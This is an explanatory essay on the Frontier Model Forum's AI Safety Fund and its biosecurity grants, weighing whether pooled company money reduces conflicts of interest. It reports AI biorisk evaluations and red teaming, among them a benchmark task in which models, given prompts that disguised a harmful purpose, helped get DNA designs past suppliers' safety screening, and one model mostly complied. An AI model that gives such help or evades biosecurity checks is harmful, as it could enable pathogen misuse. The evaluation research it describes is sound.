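# The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and its biosecurity grants: does pooled company money reduce the conflict of interest?

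## The AI Safety Fund and the conflict of interest in its money

The AI Safety Fund is a grant fund of more than $10 million that pays outside researchers to study the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 with four philanthropic partners. Part of the money has gone to biosecurity, which here means studying whether AI models could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, and how to prevent it.

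The companies that pay for this research also sell the kind of models being studied, and some findings could cost them a great deal. One difference from the usual way a company funds research on its own product is that all four companies pay into one pool, and a single selection process decides who gets the money. The founders wrote of a need for more academic research and a wider range of voices, and did not present pooling as a remedy for conflicts of interest. But they did call the researchers independent, and whether pooling helps make them so is disputed.

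### The Forum and the founding of the fund

The fund is an initiative of the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), an industry association that the same four companies founded in 2023. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, a US tax category for trade associations and business leagues rather than charities. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of the member firms make up its operating board, the firms' fees pay for its work, and it does not lobby.

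In a statement on 25 October 2023, the companies announced the fund and named Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution as the Forum's first executive director. The fullest copy of the statement is OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The philanthropic partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which makes grants for AI and data projects with a social purpose; the David and Lucile Packard Foundation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Later lists replace Schmidt with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. According to a footnote in OpenAI's copy, the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not yet formally committed any money. The Forum's own copy, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, does not include the footnote, and the Forum's later lists name Packard without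 qualification.

Earlier in 2023, the Forum's members had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. In the joint announcement, they called the fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment", since it would give outsiders money to evaluate frontier models. Its main purpose was to support new evaluations and new methods of red teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for harmful capabilities. The companies therefore had a reason to want the fund to exist and to be seen to work, whatever its grantees discovered. Besides money, outside investigators need access to the models and the freedom to report what they find.

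The main dates up to 2026 are these:

- July 2023: the four companies launch the Forum, as Reuters (2023) reported.
- 25 October 2023: the companies and their partners announce the fund. A day later its administrator, the Meridian Institute (Meridian), confirms in Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) that it will run the fund under the name Meridian Prime.
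- April 2024: the first round of grants begins, for researchers whom the fund had approached itself. The notice is the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.
- November 2024: the fund opens a call for proposals on biosecurity, Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024). Calls on cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content come out late in the same year.
- June 2025: Meridian announces that it will close, and the Forum begins to manage the fund directly. The Forum also publishes an update on the biosecurity work.
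- 11 December 2025: the Forum names the 11 grantees of the second round, who share more than $5 million. They came from a field of over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.
- August 2026: the fund's own page, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, still lists two rounds of grants. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrowly scoped projects.

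How much each funder contributed is mostly unknown. The founders announced only a total, which the Forum has repeated ever since. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (December 2023) lists, among that year's grants, $1,000,000 to the Meridian Institute for the AI Safety Fund, a little under a tenth of the total. No published figure has turned up for any of the four companies, or for Packard, Schmidt Sciences or Tallinn. US private foundations list their grants in their tax filings, so Packard's share may yet be found there.

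Whether pooling reduced the conflict of interest depends partly on the missing figures. If one company supplied most of the money, the fund was closer to single-company funding than to a pool of equals. If the philanthropic partners supplied half, the companies' share was smaller than the usual description of the fund suggests. Even then, Schmidt's past at Google would leave some doubt about how separate the philanthropic partners are from the companies.

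### Why AI companies pay for research on biological risk

A model that can help a student with a failed cell culture can, in principle, help someone grow a virus to cause harm. AI companies have difficulty judging how much practical difference such help makes, because few of their staff have spent years working in a laboratory. In its June 2025 update, *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum said that whether frontier models could enable malicious actors to do dangerous virology work was a critical question for developers and regulators.

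Researchers mostly approach the question in one of two ways. They can build a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which they score AI models. Or they can run an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much AI helps by comparing people who have it with people who do not. A benchmark is quicker to repeat when a new model comes out, but an uplift study addresses the question more directly, because a model may answer hard questions well and still be of little use to a beginner working in a lab.

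If a model gives real help with dangerous work, its developer has reason to delay the release, limit who may use the model, or train it to refuse certain requests, all of which affect what the company can sell and when. Detailed findings are more useful for these decisions than a single alarming score. The Forum argued that one of the fund's benchmarks would show where along the path to a biological attack a model could do most harm, so that developers could deal with those points first. A company that wanted only reassurance would have little use for that information.

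Governments also read these results. The companies wrote in their joint announcement that such research would inform the controls that industry, governments and civil society need. A strong finding of uplift would support the case for compulsory testing before release, while a weak one would support the view that existing safeguards are enough. Another motive, which Meridian Prime gave in its biosecurity call, is that proper testing would help build public trust in AI as its use in biotechnology grows. That trust is commercially valuable, but it depends on people believing the tests, which is harder when the companies being tested have paid for them.

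### Conflict of interest and its two kinds

A payer or researcher has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose by what the research finds. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing. A researcher with a conflict can do scrupulous work, and a payer with one may never try to influence anybody. The worry is about the effect of such conflicts across many studies and many small decisions, most of which outsiders will never see.

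The AI Safety Fund's design creates a conflict of interest. At the start of the first round, the fund's managers said they would support only projects on deployed versions of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models. The four companies that pay for the fund make several of the best-known such models, so a biosecurity grantee will often be testing a funder's product.

The companies have two kinds of interest in the results. A firm-specific interest is something one company wants and its rivals do not. Suppose a grantee scores four companies' models on how readily they help someone culture a dangerous virus. Google would like its model to rank safest, and each of the other companies would like the same for its own. A test that quietly favoured one company would hurt the other three.

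A shared interest is something that all the paying companies want. Suppose instead that an uplift study finds that novices with any leading AI model do far better at a risky laboratory procedure than novices with only a search engine. This finding would strengthen the case for costly regulation of all four companies without putting any of them at a disadvantage to the others. All four would have preferred a finding of no difference.

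Real interests are less neat than these examples. A company that releases a model in the false belief that it is harmless may later be held responsible for a catastrophe, so it has good reason to want the truth even when it is inconvenient. The four companies may also disagree about regulation, since one might welcome a rule that another could not afford to follow. The distinction is still useful because a measure that weakens one kind of interest may not affect the other.

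### What medicine has found about sponsors and results

AI biosecurity research is too young and too small for anyone to count how often company funding goes together with company-friendly findings. Medical researchers have made such counts for more than twenty years. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), a review in the medical journal *BMJ*, drew on 30 studies of the question. The fullest later treatment is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by other sources.

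Lundh and colleagues reviewed papers that compared sets of sponsored drug trials with other trials, rather than reviewing individual trials themselves. They found 75 such papers, 27 of them new since the review's previous edition, and combined the results where the data allowed it.

They express the differences as risk ratios, where 1 means that an outcome is equally common in sponsored and independently financed studies. For results that favoured the sponsor's product on efficacy (whether the treatment works), the ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 independently financed studies gave a favourable result, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. For favourable overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues graded the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

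The review gives little support to the explanation that sponsored trials are badly run. Sponsored and other studies did not differ in how they assigned patients to groups, how completely they followed patients up, or selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checklists for trial quality do not explain.

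According to a Medical Xpress (2017) report on the review, bias can enter in several ways, including through the framing of the question, the design and analysis of the study, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. A trial can be carried out flawlessly and still compare a new drug with too weak a dose of the old one. Similarly, an AI study could carefully test a task on which nobody expected the model to help.

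Part of the gap may also have a more innocent explanation. Nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random, and a company may simply pay for trials of the drugs it has most reason to believe in, which would do well whoever paid. But the review also found that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Better drugs would not explain conclusions that are more favorable than the results. That figure comes from only six papers, so it is weak evidence on its own.

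The review's searches ended in 2015. The journal version by Lundh and colleagues uses the same searches, and there appears to be no newer edition.

The review by Lundh and colleagues gives good reason to take the AI Safety Fund's conflict of interest seriously, and to look for its effects in the choice of questions and the wording of conclusions as well as in the methods. But it does not test pooling, because it compared industry sponsorship with other sponsorship, not studies funded by one company with studies funded jointly by several rivals. The outcome it counted was success for the sponsor's own product, an interest almost entirely specific to one firm, so the review provides little evidence about what happens when a whole industry would prefer the same answer.

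The studies also differ in what they measure. Biosecurity researchers ask whether a model is dangerous, and the nearest medical counterpart is a trial's findings on harm. The review had only four papers on harms, which gave a ratio of 1.37 with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. Lundh and colleagues described sponsored and other studies as similar on harms and graded the evidence as very low in quality. The interval is wide enough to be consistent with either a large bias towards the sponsor or no bias.

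### Three views of pooling

The medical evidence does not address whether pooling reduces the conflict of interest, so arguments about the fund have to rest on how it works. One view is that pooled money is more independent than a single company's, because no funder can steer the research towards its own product without the others objecting. A more sceptical view is that pooling removes only the rivalry between the funders, who all still want research that does not lead to expensive rules. A third view is that the number of funders matters much less than the rules for spending the money, so one company bound by strict rules could be a better sponsor than four that can spend as they like.

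These views differ on who chose the grantees, what the grantees were allowed to ask and publish, and how much they depend on the funding companies for income. Readers can check these facts, at least to some extent.

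## The biosecurity projects the fund has paid for

The AI Safety Fund has made two rounds of grants, and both included biosecurity projects. The first round produced two benchmarks, one on practical virology and one on bacterial threats. The second added at least three biological projects. The grantees' findings are some evidence about the conflict of interest. If the companies paying for the research could sway it in their favor, grantees should rarely have published findings that made the companies' products look dangerous.

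### The first round

In the April 2024 notice from the Frontier Model Forum, the fund's managers said the first grants would pay for new ways of evaluating frontier models, including benchmarks and red teaming. They promised to name the grantees that July and to put the results on the fund's website. The next grantmaking update in the Forum's list of fund news came out in November. No full list of first-round grantees with amounts has turned up, so the share that went to biosecurity is unknown. The fund held just over $10 million, and the second round took more than $5 million. That leaves about $5 million for first-round grants, running costs and any unspent money, so the first-round amount for biosecurity can't have been very large.

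Two biosecurity projects are known by name. In its June 2025 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that it had supported a virology benchmark from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and a bacterial benchmark from Nemesys Insights, a research company. The Forum did not say which funding round paid for them, but it was almost certainly the first, because the Forum described both as completed earlier in 2025 and the second call for proposals had closed only that January. The Forum was also financing a laboratory trial with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, but listed that trial separately from the fund's benchmarks.

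### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), is a set of 322 questions about practical work with viruses. The questions combine text with original micrographs and photographs. SecureBio built the test with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and UFABC, a Brazilian university. They consulted virologists in creating it, according to Chow's *TIME* report, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The Forum calls the test "expert-validated".

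Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who helped write the test, told Chow that AI models were already fairly strong on academic information. Nobody knew whether they could also give detailed practical help. Much of what a virologist knows is not in any paper, because people learn it from colleagues or by looking at many samples. Donoughe and his colleagues therefore wrote questions that a search engine could not answer. A typical question describes a failed experiment and asks what probably went wrong.

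SecureBio says the VCT covers virology methods with dual-use potential, meaning they serve legitimate research but could also be misused. The test excludes general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous. Leaving out the hazardous material makes the test safer to share, but it also makes a VCT score indirect evidence about the most dangerous work. Reading the score as a measure of risk requires assuming that a model good at solving ordinary laboratory problems would also be good at solving the most dangerous ones.

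Virologists with doctoral-level training and internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their declared areas of expertise, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. It outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

| Who took the test | Score | Source |
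|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% | Chow |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 26.9% | Chow |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | Chow |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | Chow |
| o3 | 43.8% | Chow |
| GPT-5.5, version before release, April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |

The virologists answered only some of the questions, so their average is not strictly comparable with the models' scores. The comparison by specialty avoids that problem.

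In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each benchmark ten times. The best score on the VCT questions that need no image rose more than fourfold over that period. Justen also co-wrote the VCT and so has a stake in it, but none of the companies ran this check.

In April 2026, SecureBio spent a week testing GPT-5.5 before its release. The model scored higher than every expert who had taken the VCT, as only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done. By then, comparing models with people on the test was no longer very informative. GPT-5.5 refused none of the questions, but OpenAI had switched off its filters for biological content during the assessment, so an ordinary user might have had some questions blocked.

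It is less clear what such a score means for the real danger. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models quickly reach the top of the published biology benchmarks, even those built around practical skills. It thought the implications were hard to judge because benchmarks leave out many complications of real work. It argued that researchers would probably need hands-on uplift studies to answer people who think physical obstacles will defeat would-be attackers anyway.

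SecureBio's *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question and names it as a focus of the team's 2026 work. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives a reason not to dismiss the scores altogether. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer tell models apart, but that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks.

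Philanthropic money also paid for work on the VCT. In March 2025 Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) recorded a $37,000 grant, recommended by the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy, to measure how a group of experts performs on the test. A lone virologist is a rather weak standard of comparison, because people in a laboratory ask each other for help. The grant is small next to a typical one from the AI Safety Fund, but it shows that an outside philanthropy also had an interest in how the test's results would be interpreted.

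### Whether the companies wanted this result

Models from three of the four paying companies could be compared with the virologists, and the results were uncomfortable for all three companies. According to Chow, virtually every model outperformed the experts. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted more than voluntary action and argued that developers should be required to have new models evaluated before release. Mueller and Donoughe report that the VCT later came up throughout a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and biology.

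A result like this goes against the interest that the companies share. The fund nevertheless paid for the work and the Forum publicised it.

SecureBio and its co-authors had sent the companies the results months before publication, and the companies' responses were uneven. OpenAI told *TIME* that it had added safeguards against biological misuse to its newest models and that, by its own figures, the safeguards had caught 98.7% of the unsafe conversations in a thousand hours of red teaming. Anthropic reported VCT results in its system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, but did not propose specific measures in response. Google declined to comment. xAI, which does not pay into the fund, published a risk framework in which it acknowledged the research and said it would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards.

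There are reasons not to make too much of the companies' willingness to pay for bad news. A headline that a chatbot outperforms virologists is alarming, but it is also good advertising for a company that sells AI to scientists. Hendrycks also proposed remedies the companies could accept. He wanted developers to restrict the unfiltered models to trusted researchers, not to stop building them, and he thought the industry could do this itself. And the VCT would have been hard to suppress, since its authors worked at several institutions and had at least one other source of money. A result that came only from the fund's grantees and called for the companies to delay a product would be a harder test of their tolerance for bad news.

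The companies have also found the VCT useful. Mueller and Donoughe say that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks. Outside the industry, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites both the VCT paper and the Forum's June 2025 update. The Forum has said that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology can obtain the questions, so people outside a company can also run the test on its models.

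### The bacterial biothreat benchmark

Nemesys Insights aimed to measure more than laboratory knowledge. Its researchers worked with a second company, Frontier Design Group, to map the activities that make up a biological attack using bacteria, then wrote questions to see where an AI model would help. They published the work as three papers in December 2025. Six months earlier, the Forum had said that publication was waiting for an information hazard review, a check on whether a finding could help someone cause harm.

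The first paper explains why the researchers thought a new benchmark was needed. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, had three complaints about existing tests:

- The questions are a loose collection, with no account of how they relate to each other. A model could fail three quarters of them and still answer the quarter that, taken together, gives fairly complete instructions for one part of an attack.
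- The tests pay too little attention to who is asking. A state laboratory and a small extremist group need different help. The small group is the likelier attacker and has more to gain from a model, because it starts with less skill.
- The tests concentrate on biology, although an attacker also needs to plan and to avoid discovery.

An example in the paper shows the problem with a single total score. A hypothetical benchmark has 100 questions in ten groups, each measuring a different aspect of the risk. One model answers four questions correctly in every group, for a total of 40. Another answers 50 correctly, all in five groups that measure things such as accuracy and novelty, and none in the groups that measure potential damage. The second model looks more dangerous if only the totals are compared, but this is much less obvious when the groups are scored separately.

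To avoid this, Ackerman and colleagues built a hierarchy and assigned every question a place in it. Ten biosecurity specialists, whose backgrounds included the FBI, the White House science office and university medicine, helped to define 9 broad categories of activity and 27 narrower elements. They then identified 117 tasks, marked each as essential or merely helpful to an attacker, and gave a rough opinion of how much AI could contribute to it.

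Next, the researchers worked out what an attacker might ask. Seven specialists and eight people without much biological training wrote the queries. The researchers included the second group to imitate attackers with little expertise. At least three people worked on each task, and five on those where the specialists expected AI to help most. They produced 2,991 queries. The researchers then removed those that anyone could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

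Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, describe how the queries became prompts, the exact wording an evaluator gives to a model. They collected more than 7,000 candidates by inviting people to write prompts online, red teaming and searching existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates, judged which prompts would reveal uplift over ordinary search tools, and checked the remaining prompts for quality, which left a final set of 1,010.

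The third paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), describes a trial of the benchmark. The researchers put the prompts to one frontier model, had people assess the responses, and analysed the risk along several dimensions. They concluded that the benchmark is a workable and quick way to assess a model's biosecurity risk, find its main sources, and decide what to fix first. The abstract does not name the model or say how dangerous it turned out to be.

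The researchers published the categories and elements, which they considered too general to add anything to the open literature. Only vetted users can see the ordered list of 117 tasks, because an attacker could use it as a plan. The restriction seems right, but it means that most outsiders can check how the researchers built the hierarchy but not whether its tasks are the right ones. Ackerman and colleagues also admit a weakness that review cannot fix. As far as they know, nobody who writes such benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so they have to reason from past cases.

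This result was much less awkward for the paying companies than the VCT's, because it produced no headline comparing a named product with human experts, and its main output is a tool that developers can use in private. Some of the definitions also suit the companies. Ackerman and colleagues took their description of benchmarking from the Forum, and they counted only help that goes beyond existing sources, which excludes anything a model merely repeats from the web. That exclusion is reasonable, since information that is already easy to find adds little to the danger. But they did count a model as giving uplift if it gathers scattered information much faster than a person could. They also included unskilled attackers and non-biological tasks, which widened the search for risk and made unwelcome findings more likely.

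Nemesys has been more specific elsewhere. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) includes an assessment in which Nemesys put 120 biological prompts to Amazon's model. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that specialists had marked as ones it should definitely refuse. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary, though not sufficient, to cross Amazon's critical threshold for biological threats. Nemesys has therefore reported unfavourable figures for a single developer's named model. This counts against the assumption that money from several companies always produces franker reports, though it does not prove that pooled money made Nemesys more cautious, since the bacterial trial had a different purpose.

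### The second round

The second round was open to applicants, and universities passed the call on to their staff. For example, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund awards* (2024) advertised the biosecurity and cybersecurity parts of the round. The fund awarded 11 grants from more than 100 proposals, a success rate of at most 11%. The average grant was at least $455,000, but the Frontier Model Forum did not publish the individual amounts.

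Three of the projects are plainly about biosecurity and a fourth is probably biological:

- The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) is using AI to detect "protein mimetic biothreats", apparently molecules that imitate dangerous natural proteins, with a system called BioSentinel.
- Faculty AI, a British company, is automating red teaming for biosecurity risks, so that software does some of the probing that people now do by hand.
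- SecureBio is evaluating whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions, can execute tasks that could enable large-scale harm.
- FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, is developing benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design. Its usual field is biology, but the project's title mentions neither biology nor misuse.

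If all four projects received the average grant, they would account for about $1.8 million. The other seven deal with cybersecurity and with the oversight and safety of AI systems more generally. One of these is a benchmark and uplift study by Nemesys Insights on "ICS", which usually stands for industrial control systems, the systems that run factories and power stations. Both known biosecurity grantees from the first round therefore received money again, although Nemesys received it for work in another field.

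The projects differ in how much trouble they could cause the companies paying for them. Caltech's could cause the least, because a better detector of dangerous molecules protects everybody and, judging by its title, the project need not involve scoring any company's model. Faculty AI's could produce more embarrassing results, since a tool that finds failures cheaply will find more of them, though developers would also like to have it for their own testing. FutureHouse's benchmarks might show that models design experiments well, which is a selling point but also a concern if the experiments could be used to cause harm.

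SecureBio's subject is the most likely to produce bad news for the companies, and the team has since published a study in the same area. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as agents on three kinds of laboratory-related work: designing pieces of DNA, getting such designs past DNA suppliers' safety checks on orders, and programming a laboratory robot. For comparison, biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the biologists averaged 0.33 for DNA design, 0.22 for the safety checks and 0.20 for the robot. Wherever a model gave enough answers to score, it outperformed the median biologist.

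The gap probably overstates the models' advantage. All three tasks required writing code, which suits language models but is not how most biologists would approach DNA design. Some of the biologists' errors were programming errors, and Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have improved their scores. To check one of the results outside the computer, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for a real robot, with a human assistant passing back error messages. The DNA assembly succeeded in all three attempts.

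It isn't clear that the AI Safety Fund paid for this study. Liu and colleagues thank Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unnamed "additional collaborator organizations". The fund may be one of these, since Mueller and Donoughe list several grants from the Forum in 2025, including support for research on AI agents. But Anthropic and OpenAI used tasks from the benchmark in model reports between May and August 2025, months before the Forum announced the second-round grants, so the grant can have paid for part of the work at most.

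If the fund did contribute, the study is a rare case of a grantee publishing figures that compare the companies that finance the fund. For the task about supplier safety checks, Liu and colleagues worded the prompt to hide its harmful purpose. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still detected that purpose and refused every time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview mostly complied, and its average score of 0.78 was higher than any biologist's. Google had reason to dislike that comparison, which its rivals had reason to welcome. The high scores overall were unwelcome to all of them, because Liu and colleagues concluded that developers should prevent models from helping with this task altogether.

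Refusals are an imperfect measure of caution, however. When SecureBio ran the same task on GPT-5.5 before its release, the model fully or partly refused 23% of the time but typically still submitted a partly correct answer.

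## The case that pooled money is more independent than one company's

The companies behind the AI Safety Fund have called it independent more often than they have explained what makes it independent. In the founding announcement, the Frontier Model Forum called the researchers independent and said that an advisory committee of outside experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience would help the Meridian Institute. Six months later, the Forum described the fund as "administered independently" and said it would make "independent, standardized evaluations" possible. Meridian described its own role as a partnership with the Forum that would draw on the companies' expertise to benefit everyone working on AI.

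The argument behind these statements is roughly that the companies have the money and know the models best, while outsiders have distance and a wider range of views. A shared fund combines the two without putting any one company in charge. A developer that hires an evaluator to test its own model can choose the evaluator, agree on the questions in advance and decide whether to hire the same people again. It gives up some of that control when it pays into a pool with three others. The founders did not spell out their reasoning, but pooling could plausibly help in five ways.

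### How pooling could help

The simplest argument is that pooling makes a researcher less dependent on any one company's money. If her only sponsor is the company she is testing, she can lose all her funding by displeasing it. If the money comes from a pool, a company that dislikes her results can stop contributing, but the other companies' money is still there. This protects her only if no company supplies most of the pool, the companies have already paid in or are bound to pay, and her contract is with the fund rather than with them. Outsiders can't check whether one company supplies most of the money, because the companies haven't published how much each one contributed.

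Rivalry between the companies could also help. If one company tried to soften the wording of a poor score, its rivals would have no reason to agree, and their scientists would be well placed to notice. But the rivals would have to know about the attempt, and they might never hear of a private request to the administrator. The study would also have to cover several companies' models, since otherwise there is no comparison to distort. And the companies would have to be real competitors, with no agreement to overlook each other's weak spots. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Google in Anthropic, so these four companies are not complete rivals.

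When an outside administrator decides who gets a company's money, the researcher never has to negotiate with the company whose model she is studying. This works only if the administrator's decision is final, the companies' staff do not score the applications, and the administrator is not hoping for more business from the same companies. The founding announcement settled none of these points. It gave company experts a place on the advisory committee but did not specify how much weight their advice would carry, so whether Meridian was in fact independent of the companies depends on how it chose the grantees.

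The philanthropic partners sell no AI models, so they don't lose customers when research finds something alarming about one. If the companies pressured a grantee, the partners could object or make the matter public. To be an effective check, they would need a real say in decisions, a large enough share of the funding that the companies would miss it, and no substantial investments in AI companies. Even then, a donor who gives out of fear of advanced AI may prefer frightening results to reassuring ones. That would usefully offset some of the companies' opposite preference, but it would not make the donor neutral.

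Finally, a shared fund can pay for one test that every developer uses. If each company commissions its own benchmark, four teams of virologists do much the same work, nobody can compare the scores, and each company can publish whichever test makes its model look best. A common test avoids these problems and saves money, but it requires researchers to have access to all the models on equal terms, with the same safety filters switched on or off. The fund's rule that it would support work only on deployed models makes access easier, because a researcher can usually use a deployed model as an ordinary customer, without asking the developer for special access, but her results then arrive after the release. Several developers now cite SecureBio's evaluations, so a common test is achievable. This is mainly an argument that pooled research is more useful, and it bears on independence only because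 a company can no longer choose its own test.

Most of these mechanisms guard against one company acting alone. Air pollution research provides the best evidence that jointly financed studies can also produce results unwelcome to a whole industry.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a Boston non-profit that pays for research on air pollution and health. Its main sponsors are the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, and vehicle manufacturers. In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require manufacturers to test the health effects of their emissions. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), a set of slides by the institute's president, describes the result as "dueling, defensive science" that did little for anyone's understanding. To get research that both sides could trust,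 the head of EPA and the industry's chief executives launched the institute in 1980.

Its design separates the money from the science in several places:

- **Money.** EPA and the vehicle industry normally provide equal shares of the core budget.
- **Board.** Greenbaum (2012), in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, told a congressional subcommittee that EPA's administrator and the industry both have to agree to the board's members, none of whom may be a sponsor's current employee.
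- **Choosing the research.** The board appoints a Research Committee without asking for the sponsors' approval. The committee writes the calls for applications, selects the studies and oversees them until the researchers hand in their final report.
- **Judging the results.** A separate Review Committee, which has no part in choosing or overseeing studies, then examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. According to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI's Research and Review Processes*, the institute publishes the two together, whether the findings are positive or negative.

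The sponsors still have some influence. They help shape the five-year research plan, and under the Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* they may comment on a draft call for applications. They may not apply for money or take part in funding decisions, and their employees may not sit on either committee. As limited exceptions, the institute may take a sponsor's employee on a site visit, or ask one to review a special report, if that person has expertise that is hard to find elsewhere.

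Researchers are free to publish in journals, but they must also give the institute a full report of every analysis they performed, and the institute has a contractual right to the underlying data. This makes it harder for researchers to withhold a result because they think a sponsor would dislike it.

Nearly all of this is the institute's description of itself. An early outside check came in 1986 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* reported that officials at EPA and in the industry considered the institute's work credible and objective. However, the institute had finished only 4 projects by then, with 49 under way, and few of the results can have hurt anyone's interests much.

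### The reanalysis of the air-pollution studies

A more demanding test came in the 1990s, when two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Harvard Six Cities Study (1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society study (1995) followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found a corresponding difference of 17% in the 50 cities with data on fine particles. The EPA relied partly on these results when it set a new national standard for fine particles in 1997.

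Industries that depended on fossil fuels pushed back against the studies. Critics, including some academic scientists, argued that the researchers might not have properly accounted for smoking, lack of exercise or changes in pollution over time. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted outsiders to see the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society therefore asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis and offered full access to their records.

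According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the institute's board appointed a nine-member expert panel and ruled out anyone who had been affiliated with either study. But the panel included a published critic of the evidence, Suresh Moolgavkar of the University of Washington. A scientist from the oil company Mobil sat on a separate advisory board, alongside people from the EPA and the car workers' union. That advisory board could comment on the plan and on early progress, but it did not choose the analysts or carry out the analysis.

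Thirteen teams applied. The panel looked for experience and the ability to criticize independently. It then checked the leading candidates for conflicts on both sides, such as having done research meant to advance a position on the new standard, worked closely with the original scientists, or helped write EPA's review of the evidence. It recommended a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The original scientists supplied data and answered questions but did none of the reanalysis.

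Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. The audit found a few errors, none of which materially changed the results, and the repeated calculations nearly matched the originals. The table gives the original and repeated results as relative risks, so the original Six Cities difference of 26% appears as 1.26.

| Study | Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Original relative risk | Reanalysis |
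|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

Next, the team tried to make the association go away. They added personal characteristics that the original analyses had left out, tried other statistical models, and brought in facts about each city, such as income, temperature and the number of hospital beds. Most of this made little difference. Some of it did matter:

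- Allowing for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, weakened the association between fine particles and deaths.
- So did allowing for the fact that neighbouring cities tend to resemble each other in both pollution and mortality.
- In the Six Cities data, taking account of the fall in particle levels over the years reduced the association substantially, though it remained statistically significant.
- The association tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school.

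The team concluded that the original findings held up, but that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths. A special panel of Review Committee members and outside experts agreed. The institute's private sponsors did not review the report before it came out.

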